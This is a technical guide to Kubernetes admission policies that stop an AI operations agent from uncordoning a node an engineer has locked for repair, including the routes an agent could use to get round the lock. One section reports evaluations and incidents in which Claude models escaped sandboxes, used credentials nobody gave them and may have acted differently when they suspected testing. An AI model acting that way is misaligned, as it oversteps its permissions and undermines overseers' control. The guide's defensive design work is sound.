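In CEL, `||` means "or" and `!` means "not". The API server accepts a write only if every validation is true, so each one starts with the cases it doesn't apply to. The second, for example, is true if the node wasn't cordoned before the write or is still cordoned after it. Otherwise the write is an uncordon, and the old owner has to match the caller.

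Validation 1 checks the name that the mutating policy has just written, because mutating webhooks run after mutating policies and one of them could change the annotation. Validation runs after both, and KEP-3962 recommends using it to check the final state of anything that a policy has mutated. If someone deletes the mutating policy, Validation 1 also makes the API server refuse new cordons instead of storing them without an owner.

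Validation 2 makes an exception for a cordon with no owner's name. Admission policies don't check objects already stored, so a node cordoned before the policy was installed has no recorded owner, and without the exception nobody could uncordon it. If one of those nodes is under repair, an administrator should write the owner's name on it before creating the binding, because validation 3 would refuse the edit afterwards.

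The validating policy also covers `nodes/status`, so that nobody can rewrite the name through a status update. Kubelets send most of those updates, but the rule doesn't need to exempt them, since an ordinary status update changes neither the flag nor the name. One of Kubernetes' own examples shows how to exclude kubelets by group, but doing that here would let anyone who got hold of a kubelet's credentials bypass the policy.

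### Which clusters can run them?

Both kinds of policy are stable in the current release, 1.37. The validating kind has been stable since 1.30. Kubernetes' *Mutating Admission Policy* lists the mutating kind as stable and on by default since 1.36. A list of default admission plugins for 1.36 leaves it out, probably because nobody updated the list. Cordoning a spare node and checking for the annotation would show whether the mutating kind is on.

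On older clusters the mutating policy may be unavailable. In version 1.34 it was in beta and off by default, according to Kubernetes' *Mutating Admission Policy* for that release. The validating policy can still work alone there if Dana sends one patch that sets both the flag and the annotation containing Dana's name. Validation 1 would check that the name was really Dana's. After that, `kubectl drain` works normally because it finds the node already cordoned. Plain `kubectl cordon` would fail for everyone, and people under pressure may well look for a way around the policy.

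The rule depends on reading a node's annotations, and Kubernetes' documentation is inconsistent about whether a policy can do that. *Validating Admission Policy* says a policy can read any field in the object's schema, which for a node includes annotations. Kubernetes' field-by-field reference for the same feature lists the object's name and a few other fields and rules out all other metadata. The broader statement is probably right for built-in types such as Node, because the official tutorial reads labels, which the narrower statement would also forbid. If the broader statement were wrong, the rule's expressions would fail and, with `failurePolicy: Fail`, the API server would refuse every node update.

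That is a good reason to start the validating binding with `validationActions: [Warn, Audit]`. The API server then reports refusals and errors as warnings but lets the writes through. The mutating policy has no trial mode like this. Once everything works, the administrator can switch to `[Deny, Audit]`, which refuses the write and records the refusal in the audit log, if the cluster keeps one.

Dana can then test the lock before opening the machine, much as a factory worker presses the start button:

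`kubectl uncordon node-7 --dry-run=server --as=system:serviceaccount:ai-agents:ops`

This sends the agent's uncordon through admission without storing the result. Admission should refuse it. Dana needs permission to impersonate the agent's account to run this test, and the agent shouldn't have permission to impersonate Dana's.

### Nine requests

Suppose Dana has cordoned node-7 and the agent has cordoned node-3, where a disk is failing. Both policies are in force.

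| Request | Cordoned before → after | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana uncordons node-7 | Yes → no | Allowed | The stored name is Dana's |
| The agent uncordons node-7 | Yes → no | Refused | The stored name is Dana's |
| The agent writes its own name on node-7 and clears the flag in one patch | Yes → no | Refused | Validation 2 reads the old name |
| The agent changes only the name on node-7 | Yes → yes | Refused | Validation 3 protects the name |
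| The agent adds a label to node-7 | Yes → yes | Allowed | The flag and name stay the same |
| The kubelet on node-7 updates the node's status | Yes → yes | Allowed | The flag and name stay the same |
| The agent undoes an old repair by writing back node-7 as it was before the cordon | Yes → no | Refused | The stored name is Dana's |
| The agent uncordons node-3 | Yes → no | Allowed | The stored name is the agent's |
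| Lee runs `kubectl cordon node-7` | Yes → yes | No write to check | kubectl finds the flag already set |

In the earlier story, the second of these requests succeeded. Now it fails with an error that includes "cordoned by dana@example.com", so the agent learns who cordoned the node even if it never looked for a notice. A sensible agent would then contact Dana or find capacity elsewhere. An agent determined to override Dana can't do it with this command, though it may look for other ways to reach the node.

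The agent can still cordon node-3 when its disk starts failing, and release it later if the disk turns out to be fine.

Lee is no better protected than before, because Lee's command sends no write for the policies to check. Sending the patch by hand wouldn't help, because the first policy acts only when the flag changes, and the flag is already true. Dana's uncordon therefore still ends the cordon for both of them. Lee can find out whom to talk to by reading the annotation, but protecting them both would require a record that can hold more than one name.

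### When the agent got there first

An ownership rule creates a new problem if the agent has already cordoned node-7 when Dana arrives to repair it. Dana's `kubectl drain` doesn't set the flag again, so the cordon still belongs to the agent. The rule therefore lets the agent uncordon the node during the repair. If the agent doesn't, Dana can't uncordon it at the end.

Dana could ask the agent to uncordon the node and then cordon it again, but pods might arrive in between. A better answer is to let a person take over an agent's cordon without releasing it. One more alternative at the end of validation 3 would do it:

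```
|| (variables.oldOwner.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:ai-agents:') &&
    !variables.caller.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:') &&
    variables.newOwner == variables.caller)
```

With this addition, Dana can replace the agent's name with `dana@example.com` while the node stays cordoned, and the agent can then no longer uncordon it. The last line stops Dana from writing anyone else's name. The agent can't replace Dana's name in the same way, because the old owner has to be an agent and the caller can't be a service account.

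Dana still has to remember to do it, so company procedure should be to check the name before starting any repair, even when the node already shows SchedulingDisabled.

### A weaker rule for agents only

A company may not want to stop Lee from uncordoning Dana's node. If its worry is the agent, it can use a class rule, which bars agents from releasing a person's cordon and leaves people free to release anyone's. The first policy still records the name. Validation 2 changes to this:

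```
!variables.wasCordoned || variables.isCordoned ||
!variables.caller.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:ai-agents:') ||
variables.oldOwner.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:ai-agents:')
```

An uncordon now passes if the caller isn't an agent or if an agent placed the cordon. A cordon with no name recorded counts as a person's, which is the safer assumption. Validation 3 needs the same two conditions. Without them, an agent could replace Dana's name with its own and then uncordon the node.

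The two rules treat the agent's attempt on Dana's cordon in the same way and differ on almost everything else:

| Request | Owner rule | Class rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uncordons a node that Dana cordoned | Refused | Refused |
| Lee uncordons a node that Dana cordoned | Refused | Allowed |
| Dana uncordons a node that the agent cordoned | Refused until Dana takes it over | Allowed |
| A second agent uncordons a node that the first one cordoned | Refused | Allowed |
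| An upgrade program outside `ai-agents` uncordons Dana's node | Refused | Allowed |
| The agent uncordons its own cordon while Dana is using it | Allowed | Allowed |

The class rule causes fewer practical problems than the owner rule. If Dana goes home and forgets node-7, any colleague can uncordon it. The class rule also works where engineers share a login, since it requires only that the caller not be an agent. And it is less likely to break existing automation. Some maintenance programs cordon a node under one account and uncordon it under another, and the owner rule would leave those nodes cordoned until someone noticed.

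The class rule works only if the company knows which accounts belong to agents. Suppose another team installs an agent in a namespace called `monitoring`, or an engineer runs a coding agent on a laptop with a personal login. Under the class rule, both count as people and can uncordon node-7. The owner rule blocks the first without anyone having to list it as an agent, because its account isn't Dana's. It also blocks the second unless it uses Dana's login.

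The class rule is probably better for a small team with one agent and a few engineers who talk to each other. It prevents the accident in Dana's story, and the remaining risk is a colleague's mistake, which the team already accepts. The owner rule makes more sense where several teams or several agents share a cluster, or where uncordoning a node by mistake would do serious damage, whoever did it.

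Only the owner rule passes the third of the six tests, which requires that nobody except the owner can release the lock. Under the class rule, Dana's cordon is a lock against the listed agents but only a tag for everyone else.

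## Can Kyverno or Gatekeeper enforce that rule?

Kyverno can enforce all three parts of the rule. Gatekeeper, another third-party policy engine, can reject the agent's request to uncordon the node, but its own tools can't reliably record that Dana placed the cordon. A company that already keeps its cluster policies in one of these engines may still prefer to put the rule there.

### What each engine receives

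Both engines run as webhooks, outside the API server, and receive the inputs that the rule needs under slightly different names:

| Input | Kyverno's newer policies | Kyverno's older policies | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sent the request | `request.userInfo.username` | `{{request.userInfo.username}}` | `input.review.userInfo.username` |
| The node before the write | `oldObject` | `{{request.oldObject}}` | `input.review.oldObject` |
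| The node after the write | `object` | `{{request.object}}` | `input.review.object` |

Both engines can also scan existing objects in the cluster for policy violations. A scan can't check this rule because it has no requester to compare with the owner, so the engine has to catch the agent's uncordon as it happens. Gatekeeper's *Admission Review Input* warns that the user's details are missing during audits, Gatekeeper's term for these scans, and KodeKloud, a training company, makes the same point about Kyverno's scans.

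### The rule in Kyverno

Kyverno's newer policy types use CEL, the language of Kubernetes' built-in policies, so most of the rule carries over. This example contains the check on uncordoning:

```yaml
apiVersion: policies.kyverno.io/v1
kind: ValidatingPolicy
metadata:
  name: reserve-uncordon
spec:
  validationActions: [Deny]
  evaluation:
    background:
      enabled: false
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
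    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
      resources: ["nodes", "nodes/status"]
  variables:
  - name: wasCordoned
    expression: "oldObject.spec.?unschedulable.orValue(false)"
  - name: isCordoned
    expression: "object.spec.?unschedulable.orValue(false)"
  - name: owner
    expression: "oldObject.metadata.?annotations[?'example.com/cordoned-by'].orValue('')"
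  validations:
  - expression: >-
      !variables.wasCordoned || variables.isCordoned ||
      variables.owner == '' ||
      variables.owner == request.userInfo.username
    message: "only the account that cordoned this node may uncordon it"
```

Kyverno needs no separate binding object. An administrator can add the other two validations from the built-in version to the same list. A second policy, a MutatingPolicy, records the owner by writing `request.userInfo.username` into the annotation when the flag changes from false to true. The built-in mutation is a good starting point, but the administrator should cordon a spare node and check that the name appears in the annotation.

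With Kyverno's default settings, however, neither policy does anything. Kyverno ignores the kinds of object on its resource filter list, which by default includes `[Node,*,*]` for nodes and `[Node/*,*,*]` for their subresources, such as status. An administrator has to remove both filters before Kyverno can check every write that the policy names. Otherwise the agent can still uncordon node-7, even though the policy is installed and looks correct. Dana would discover this by testing the agent's uncordon as a dry run.

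According to its documentation, Kyverno by default also exempts requests from the kubelets and from all service accounts in the `kube-system` namespace, where many of the cluster's own programs run. Dana's agent is in `ai-agents`, so Kyverno checks its requests. If the agent were in `kube-system`, Kyverno would let it uncordon any node.

The exemption can also leave the wrong owner on a node. Suppose Dana repairs node-7 and uncordons it, but the annotation with Dana's name remains. A week later, an upgrade program in `kube-system` cordons the node. Kyverno skips that request, so it doesn't replace Dana's name. Node-7 now appears to be cordoned by Dana, and Lee can't uncordon it. Adding a Kyverno mutation that deletes the name on uncordon would prevent this.

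### Older policies are on their way out

Many published Kyverno examples use an older policy type, ClusterPolicy. Kyverno (2026) officially deprecated it in version 1.19, released in August, and planned to remove it in version 1.20, expected in November. The newer policy types that replace it have been stable since version 1.18, according to Kyverno's *Overview*.

If a company writes the rule as a ClusterPolicy and later upgrades to a Kyverno version without that type, it loses the lock. This matters more for a lock than for most policies because an engineer who relied on it last month may not think to test it again. Kyverno 1.19 shows a warning when someone creates or updates a ClusterPolicy, but not for a policy that nobody changes. Kyverno's *Migrating to CEL Policies* explains how to convert old policies. The administrator can run existing tests from Kyverno's command-line tool on the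 converted policies without changing the tests.

### The "Protect Node Taints" sample

Kyverno publishes a sample policy that comes close to what Dana needs. Kyverno's *Protect Node Taints* is meant for clusters that several teams share, where one team could affect another's pods by changing a node's taints. It is a ClusterPolicy, and its main lines work like this:

| Line or block | Effect |
|---|---|
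| `validationFailureAction: Enforce` | Kyverno refuses a forbidden request instead of only reporting it |
| `background: false` | Kyverno doesn't apply the policy in its scans |
| `match`, with the kind `Node` | The policy covers nodes |
| `exclude`, with the role `cluster-admin` | Anyone with that role may change taints |
| `preconditions`, with the operation `UPDATE` | The policy ignores the creation and deletion of nodes |
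| `deny`, first condition | Refuse if the new list of taints is not equal to an empty string |
| `deny`, second condition | Refuse if the old list of taints differs from the new one |

The word `any` above the two conditions means that either one is enough for a refusal.

The second condition is the most useful because it prevents an agent without the `cluster-admin` role from removing a custom taint that Dana has put on node-7. Dana needs that role too, since the policy would otherwise block the taint from being added. Every other cluster administrator can also remove the taint, so the policy doesn't reserve it for its owner. If Dana's company gave the agent `cluster-admin`, the policy doesn't restrict the agent.

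The sample doesn't check `spec.unschedulable`. When the agent runs `kubectl uncordon node-7`, the patch clears that field but doesn't change the list of taints, so it doesn't trigger the second condition. The node controller then removes the cordon's taint in a separate write.

The first condition may have been meant to catch the first taint on a clean node. Read literally, though, it would be true for every update to a tainted node, because a list containing any taint is different from an empty string. Kyverno would then refuse the agent's uncordon by accident, since a cordoned node normally has the cordon's taint. It would also refuse a harmless new label, and Dana's uncordon unless Dana is a cluster administrator. If Kyverno doesn't treat a list and a string as unequal, the condition has no effect on a tainted node.

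A similar doubt applies to a node with no taints, because it lacks the taints field. Kyverno's *Restrict node label creation* sample supplies an empty value when the label it looks for is absent, but the taint sample has no such fallback. Anyone who wants to use the taint sample should test a label change on one node with taints and one without.

### Would the sample block a cordon's own taint?

The node controller changes the list of taints when it adds the cordon's taint to node-7. It doesn't normally have the `cluster-admin` role, so the policy by itself would block the write.

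Whether the node controller can add its taint depends on Kyverno's settings. In many clusters the node controller logs in with a service account in `kube-system`. Under the documented default, Kyverno skips that account, and the taint goes through. But some packaged installations exempt only the kubelets, so the policy applies to the node controller and the API server refuses its taint.

Dana's cordon would mostly still work, despite this, because the scheduler also checks the flag itself. The damage would be more serious when a machine fails. The node controller marks an unreachable node with a NoExecute taint so that replacements for its pods can start elsewhere. If Kyverno refuses that taint as well, checkout could stay at half capacity after a crash until someone intervenes. An administrator who installs the sample should cordon a spare node and check that the taint appears.

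A policy that protects the flag avoids this problem because the node controller can add and remove taints without changing the flag. Dana could use both policies, as long as the taint policy explicitly exempts the node controller.

### When Kyverno places the cordon

Kyverno can also cordon a node itself. In Kyverno's *Cordon and Drain Node*, a sample policy for security incidents, an operator labels a node `testing=drain`. Kyverno then sets the node's `unschedulable` flag to true and adds a NoExecute taint. According to the sample, the label is only an example, and administrators should choose a suitable trigger for real use.

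The sample policy reacts to any update of a node that has the label, including an uncordon. If the agent uncordons the node but leaves the label, Kyverno should cordon it again, much as Red Hat's controller restores a lost cordon during a drain. Pods could still be scheduled onto the node before then, and an agent that notices the label can remove it before uncordoning.

The cordon would also have no owner under Dana's rule. Kyverno makes this kind of change through a background program with its own service account, and by default it doesn't run its policies on that account's requests. So nobody's name goes onto the node, and the exception for cordons without an owner lets anyone remove the cordon.

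### The rule in Gatekeeper

Gatekeeper's policies are usually in Rego, the language of a general policy engine called Open Policy Agent. An administrator puts the Rego code in a constraint template, then creates a constraint that applies the template to certain kinds of object, in this case nodes. These two rules refuse an uncordon by anyone but the owner, and stop anyone else from changing the owner's name:

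```rego
package reserveuncordon

violation[{"msg": msg}] {
  input.review.oldObject.spec.unschedulable == true
  not input.review.object.spec.unschedulable
  owner := input.review.oldObject.metadata.annotations["example.com/cordoned-by"]
  owner != input.review.userInfo.username
  msg := sprintf("cordoned by %v; only that account may uncordon", [owner])
}

violation[{"msg": msg}] {
  input.review.oldObject.spec.unschedulable == true
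  input.review.object.spec.unschedulable == true
  owner := input.review.oldObject.metadata.annotations["example.com/cordoned-by"]
  owner != input.review.userInfo.username
  not input.review.object.metadata.annotations["example.com/cordoned-by"] == owner
  msg := "only the owner may change the name on a cordoned node"
}
```

The two Rego rules here each describe a violation, whereas a CEL validation describes what the API server should accept. Gatekeeper refuses the write if every line of either Rego rule holds.

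A missing field causes an error in CEL, but in Rego it gives the result "undefined", and a line with an undefined result doesn't hold. This makes the first rule easy to write because, after an uncordon, `not` turns the missing flag's undefined result into true. If the cordon has no recorded owner, the third line is undefined and the rule allows the uncordon, which matches the exception in the built-in policy.

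The same behaviour could let an agent get around the second rule if the rule used `!=`, the natural choice, to compare the new annotation with the old owner. That test would catch the agent writing its own name over Dana's. If the agent deleted the annotation instead, the comparison would be undefined and the rule wouldn't apply, so the agent could then uncordon a node that no longer had an owner. The example puts `not` in front of an equality test, which catches both a replacement and a deletion.

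The administrator also needs to check that the API server sends Gatekeeper updates to `nodes/status`.

### Why Gatekeeper can't record the owner

Gatekeeper can modify objects as well as reject them, and it can identify who sent a request, though only indirectly. According to the *External Data* documentation for Gatekeeper 3.18, a mutation can send the requester's username to a provider, a small web server in the cluster. Gatekeeper then writes the provider's response into the object.

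The documentation has an example called `annotate-owner`, which labels new pods. Its provider receives the username `kubernetes-admin` and returns `admin@example.com`. For Dana's rule, the provider would have to return the username unchanged, because otherwise the owner's name would never match the login used to uncordon the node.

The larger problem is that an administrator can't make Gatekeeper write the name only when a request changes the flag from false to true. Gatekeeper's *Mutation* lists kind, name, label, namespace and scope as the ways to select objects for a change. Gatekeeper also can't alter an existing annotation, only add a new one.

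Together, these limits could give Dana's cordon to the agent:

1. At 8:55 the agent adds a label to node-7, which nobody has cordoned. Gatekeeper sees an update to a node without an owner and writes the agent's name on it.
2. At 9:00 Dana cordons the node. The annotation already exists, so Gatekeeper leaves it alone.
3. The agent is now the recorded owner. The rule lets it uncordon node-7 and refuses Dana.

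A further check that every new cordon carries the right name would expose the problem, but it would do so by refusing Dana's cordon.

A company that uses Gatekeeper can get around this fairly simply by letting Kubernetes' built-in mutating policy write the name and using Gatekeeper only to protect it. On clusters too old for that policy, Dana can send the name in the same patch as the flag, and Gatekeeper can check it.

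### Choosing between the three

| | Built-in policies | Kyverno | Gatekeeper 3.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs inside the API server | Yes | No | No |
| Can refuse the agent's uncordon | Yes | Yes, after a change to its default filters | Yes |
| Can record who cordoned the node | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |

For this one rule, the built-in policies are probably the best choice on a current cluster. They have no filters to remove, and the lock doesn't depend on another program running. With Kyverno, the API server by default refuses a request if it can't get an answer from Kyverno, which is safer for Dana but could hold up legitimate changes to nodes.

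Kyverno or Gatekeeper makes more sense where a company already runs one of them and has people who know it well. They also work on clusters too old for the stable built-in policies. Kyverno has an option to generate built-in validating policies, so a team could manage its rules in Kyverno and have the API server enforce some of them. This option is off by default.

### A bug that hid a node's old state

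All three versions of the rule depend on an accurate copy of the node as it was before the write. A Kubernetes bug disclosed in 2021 could make this copy wrong. *CVE-2021-25735* (Allclair, 2021) reports that some node updates could bypass a validating webhook if its decision relied on the node's old state. The webhook still ran, but it didn't receive the previous values of certain fields.

This bug could defeat an ownership rule. Suppose the agent uncordons node-7, and the old copy of the node that reaches the webhook already has the new value of the flag. Both the old and new copies then show an uncordoned node, so the webhook doesn't detect the change and accepts the write. If the bug affected the annotation instead, the agent could put its own name there in the same patch and pass as the owner.

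The bug affected these versions of the API server:

| Affected | Fixed in |
|---|---|
| 1.18.17 and earlier | 1.18.18 |
| 1.19.0 to 1.19.9 | 1.19.10 |
| 1.20.0 to 1.20.5 | 1.20.6 |

Version 1.21.0 included the fix. Kubernetes rated the problem medium severity. It affected only clusters with a webhook that checked nodes in this way, which can't have been very common. Kyverno's two samples for protecting taints and labels still list the fixed versions as a minimum.

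No cluster on a current release has this bug, and the built-in validating policy became stable long after the fix. The bug is still a good reason to test the refusal after an upgrade, because the policy itself could have been correct in 2021 and reviewing it would not have revealed the problem.

### A cloud service that refuses uncordons

Autopilot, a mode of Google's Kubernetes service, already has an admission check that accepts a cordon and refuses the uncordon. In *How can I uncordon a node in an automatic cluster?*, a newcomer whose cluster ran version 1.28.7 reported getting the message "Uncordon on nodes is not allowed in Autopilot." The same rule, `autogke-no-node-updates`, also blocked deleting the node. Another user advised moving the pods elsewhere and letting Autopilot remove the empty node.

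*How do I remove a bad node in a Autopilot cluster?* describes a later case, in which a user on version 1.30.9 had a node that kept evicting containers because it was short of disk space. Autopilot blocked deletion of the node but allowed a drain. The node then stayed in the cluster with scheduling disabled, still running Google's own pods, until a version upgrade replaced all the nodes.

These cases show that an admission webhook in a commercial service can distinguish setting the flag from clearing it, and allow one while blocking the other. Dana's rule relies on the same ability. Autopilot also blocks node deletion, which Dana's rule doesn't yet cover.

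GKE Autopilot refuses the owner too, so its refusals don't show that an ownership rule works. Google probably designed it this way to keep control of the machines. Google Cloud's *GKE Autopilot overview* explains that Google manages the worker nodes, including their upgrades and repairs. Google's software can evidently still remove nodes, so the arrangement is closer to a class rule that treats customers differently from the provider.

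Autopilot's customers can't add an owner rule either. According to Google Cloud's *GKE Autopilot security measures*, Autopilot rejects any ValidatingAdmissionPolicy that names nodes or their subresources. It also rejects webhooks that name them, although the page mentions this only under mutating webhooks. Wildcards don't get around the restriction. The page doesn't mention the refusal to uncordon, so a customer may learn of it only after cordoning a node. These limits on admission rules apply only to Autopilot clusters, so a company that wants Dana's rule on Google's service would need a Standard cluster.

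## What else must be closed for the lock to hold?

The ownership rule compares two usernames when someone updates the Node object. It can't help Dana if the agent logs in as Dana, deletes the rule, or reaches node-7 without updating its Node object. An administrator has to close those routes separately, and most of the controls remove something useful to the agent or an engineer.

### An agent with Dana's login

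If Dana runs a coding agent on a laptop, the agent's kubectl commands use Dana's saved login, so the ownership rule lets the agent uncordon node-7 without stealing any credentials.

Each agent therefore needs its own service account and should run somewhere without Dana's credentials, such as a container that can't read Dana's home directory. Dana loses some convenience, because the agent can no longer do everything Dana can.

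The agent's account shouldn't be able to impersonate Dana either. Kubernetes lets a caller with the `impersonate` permission send requests as someone else, and admission then receives that other username. Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* warns that impersonating a user allows anything that user could do, which here includes releasing Dana's cordon. An administrator should also keep the agent from editing its own roles and from approving client certificate requests, since a certificate can carry a person's username.

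Dana does need to impersonate the agent to test the lock, but a newer feature, constrained impersonation, lets an administrator allow Dana to act as the agent's service account only for particular operations, such as patching nodes. The feature is in beta and on by default in version 1.36, and Kubernetes' *KEP-5284* (2025) lists 1.38 as the target for a stable release. The older `impersonate` permission still works, so the administrator has to find and remove any existing broad grants.

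### Requiring a recent login

Separate accounts don't stop an agent that finds a copy of Dana's login token. The company can make such a token less useful by allowing an uncordon only after a recent multi-factor login, which Dana confirms with a phone or a hardware key.

The company's login service issues the token and includes claims, which are signed statements about the user and the login. Structured authentication, a configuration file for the API server, can pass information from those claims to admission. The relevant part of the file might look like this:

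```yaml
claimMappings:
  extra:
  - key: "example.com/recent-mfa"
    valueExpression: >-
      ('mfa' in claims.amr && claims.exp - claims.auth_time <= 3600)
      ? 'yes' : 'no'
```

The `amr` claim lists the login methods, `auth_time` is when Dana last logged in, and `exp` is when the token expires. Kubernetes' version of CEL can't read the clock, so the expression compares `exp` with `auth_time`. If the token expires within an hour of the login, nobody can use it more than an hour after the login. The login service has to supply all three claims and issue tokens that last less than an hour.

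Admission receives the result of the user's multi-factor login check in `request.userInfo.extra`, and the check on uncordoning can require "yes" whenever a person owns the cordon. The agent's own cordons need an exception, because service accounts have no multi-factor login.

Dana may have to log in again at the end of a long repair, and can't release the node if the login service is down. An agent on Dana's laptop could still use the token during that hour, so this check doesn't replace separate accounts.

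### Do agents use credentials that nobody gave them?

Anthropic tested its Claude models in more than 1,800 scenarios using a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the models could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping.

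Anthropic also published results from Siren, a similar evaluation with more than 1,700 scenarios. 杨 (2026) explains in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* that Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation (the "misuse" column below).

| Model | Used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Misuse in Siren |
|---|---|---|
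| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

Misuse was much less common among the newer models, but they still explored. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases.

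Siren is fairly close to Dana's situation. Each scenario gave the model a routine operations task and left something helpful outside the sandbox, sometimes a credential. The prompt might stress urgency, but it never gave the model permission to leave the sandbox. An agent working on the checkout alert could come across Dana's token in much the same way.

But neither set of figures measures how often an agent would borrow Dana's login. The tests as reported didn't involve a cordon or a colleague's repair. The scenarios were designed to tempt the models, which ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that the Siren rates don't estimate how often this happens in everyday use.

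The models may also have behaved better because they suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than earlier Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

In one real case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during a hacking exercise that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. A security company's scanner installed the package, and the model used the company's stolen credentials to reach more of its systems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test environments*. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found four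 incidents of unauthorised access to real systems, but no others as serious.

That search didn't cover the UK AI Security Institute's own tests. In nine of 43 runs there, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). All of these were cybersecurity exercises with safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence about how a repair agent would behave, but they do show that a model can use a stranger's credentials when those credentials help with its task.

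Clear instructions help a lot. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that recent models reached outside the sandbox in about 2% of scenarios or fewer when the prompt described the sandbox and its rules. Dana's company should tell its agent to use only its own account and to stop and report when it lacks a permission. These instructions take little effort to add, but the company should still keep Dana's token where the agent can't read it.

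### Who can change the rule?

When the API server rejects the uncordon request, an agent trying to repair checkout may conclude that the admission policy is causing the problem. If the agent can edit admission policies, it can delete this one or change its binding so that the API server only warns.

RBAC is the first defence. The agent's role shouldn't allow it to create, change or delete admission policies, their bindings or webhook configurations. Creation is included because a new mutating policy could alter other people's writes.

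The lock must also hold against cluster administrators and programs with administrator rights. An ordinary admission policy can't restrain them, because the API server doesn't apply such policies to changes in admission policies. According to Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*, this exemption prevents circular dependencies. Without it, a faulty policy could block its own removal.

Kubernetes (2026) began to close this gap in May by introducing a way to load admission policies from files on the API server's disk. Nobody can view or change these policies through the Kubernetes API, and the policies can check changes to ordinary ones. The feature was alpha in version 1.36 and reached beta in 1.37. The release announcement doesn't include the beta's default setting, so an administrator should set the `ManifestBasedAdmissionControlConfig` switch explicitly.

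The most direct option is to move Dana's two policies and their bindings into those files. Their names would have to end in `.static.k8s.io`, but the rules could stay the same. The move also closes a brief gap after an API server restarts, when the server may not yet have loaded the ordinary policies.

Alternatively, the company can keep the policies in the API and put only a guard on disk. In Kubernetes' example, the guard rejects any request to change or delete an admission object with a "protected" label. It reads the label from the existing object, as Dana's rule does with the owner's name.

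Both arrangements make maintenance harder. Each API server reads its own copy of the files, and Kubernetes doesn't keep the copies identical. An invalid file prevents an API server from starting, but if a bad edit is made while the server is running, the previous policies stay in force. Anyone who can write to the disk that holds these files can change the rule, so the agent mustn't have access to it. On a managed cloud service, the customer usually can't supply these files and has to rely on RBAC.

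### When the policy engine is down

If a webhook such as Kyverno or Gatekeeper stops responding, the API server either accepts the write (fails open) or refuses it (fails closed), depending on how the administrator configured the webhook.

Failing open is a poor choice for a lock. The same fault that takes down Kyverno may also take down half of checkout, so the agent could be trying to uncordon node-7 while nothing is checking its requests.

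Failing closed keeps node-7 cordoned, but it can cause a worse problem elsewhere. Suppose all of Kyverno's pods are on node-4, and node-4 loses power. If the webhook covers every update to nodes and their status, the node controller can't record that node-4 is unreachable. Kubernetes then doesn't evict Kyverno's pods or start replacements, so Kyverno can stay down until a person steps in.

The company can mostly avoid this by running several copies of the engine on different nodes and narrowing the webhook's match conditions. The API server evaluates those conditions itself, so it can call the engine only when a write changes the cordon flag or the owner's name. Ordinary status updates then go through during an outage. Dana still can't uncordon node-7 until the engine recovers, but that is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping the lock in force. Kubernetes' built-in policies avoid the outage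 problem altogether.

Exemptions need as much attention as outages because every account on an exemption list can open Dana's lock, as with Kyverno's default exemption for `kube-system`. The company should list accounts individually, keep agents off the list, and recheck the list whenever someone installs an agent in an exempt namespace.

Kubernetes' built-in administrators' group, `system:masters`, bypasses RBAC but not admission. The ownership rule therefore applies to its members unless someone exempts them.

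### Routes that don't uncordon the node

The remaining routes either avoid an update to the Node object or use an account that belongs to the machine.

| Route | Control | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes the Node object, and node-7 registers again without a cordon | A policy that lets only the owner delete a cordoned node | Records of dead machines can stay in the cluster |
| A program uses the kubelet's credentials | An ownership rule with no exemption for kubelets, and limits on access to the machine's disk | The agent loses some diagnostic tools |
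| A pod arrives with node-7 already chosen | A policy that refuses pods with a preset node name | Some debugging and maintenance tools stop working |
| Someone restarts or deletes the machine through the cloud provider | Limits in the provider's own permission system | The agent can't restart a machine that hangs |

Removing the agent's `delete` permission on nodes stops it from deleting them, but doesn't stop other programs that have the permission. The policy in the table applies to those programs too. It has to be separate from the rule on updates because a deletion has no new object to compare, so it reads the flag and the owner's name from the old one. In a cloud cluster, it probably also needs to exempt the controller that removes records of machines that no longer exist.

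As a second precaution, Dana can add a custom taint to the kubelet's start-up options before the repair. If node-7 registers again, it will have that taint, which keeps ordinary pods away. But the new Node object has no owner, so an agent that can patch nodes could remove the taint. Dana also has to remove the taint from the options after the repair, or node-7 will get it again the next time it registers.

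**The kubelet's credentials.** The kubelet on node-7 logs in as `system:node:node-7` and can update its own Node object. NodeRestriction, a built-in admission check, stops it from modifying other Node objects or pods on other nodes, according to Microsoft's *Use NodeRestriction admission controller*. Kubernetes' *KEP-279* adds a set of labels that kubelets can't set on themselves, and Sidero Labs' *node labels* describes similar limits on taints.

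These restrictions cover labels and taints, so Dana should assume that NodeRestriction lets a kubelet clear its own cordon flag. The ownership rule blocks that write unless someone has exempted kubelets.

The company should also keep the agent away from the credentials stored on the machine's disk. Kubernetes' Pod Security Standards can block pods that mount the disk or run with full privileges. That also blocks the usual way of debugging a node, so engineers may need a separate debugging namespace that the agent can't access.

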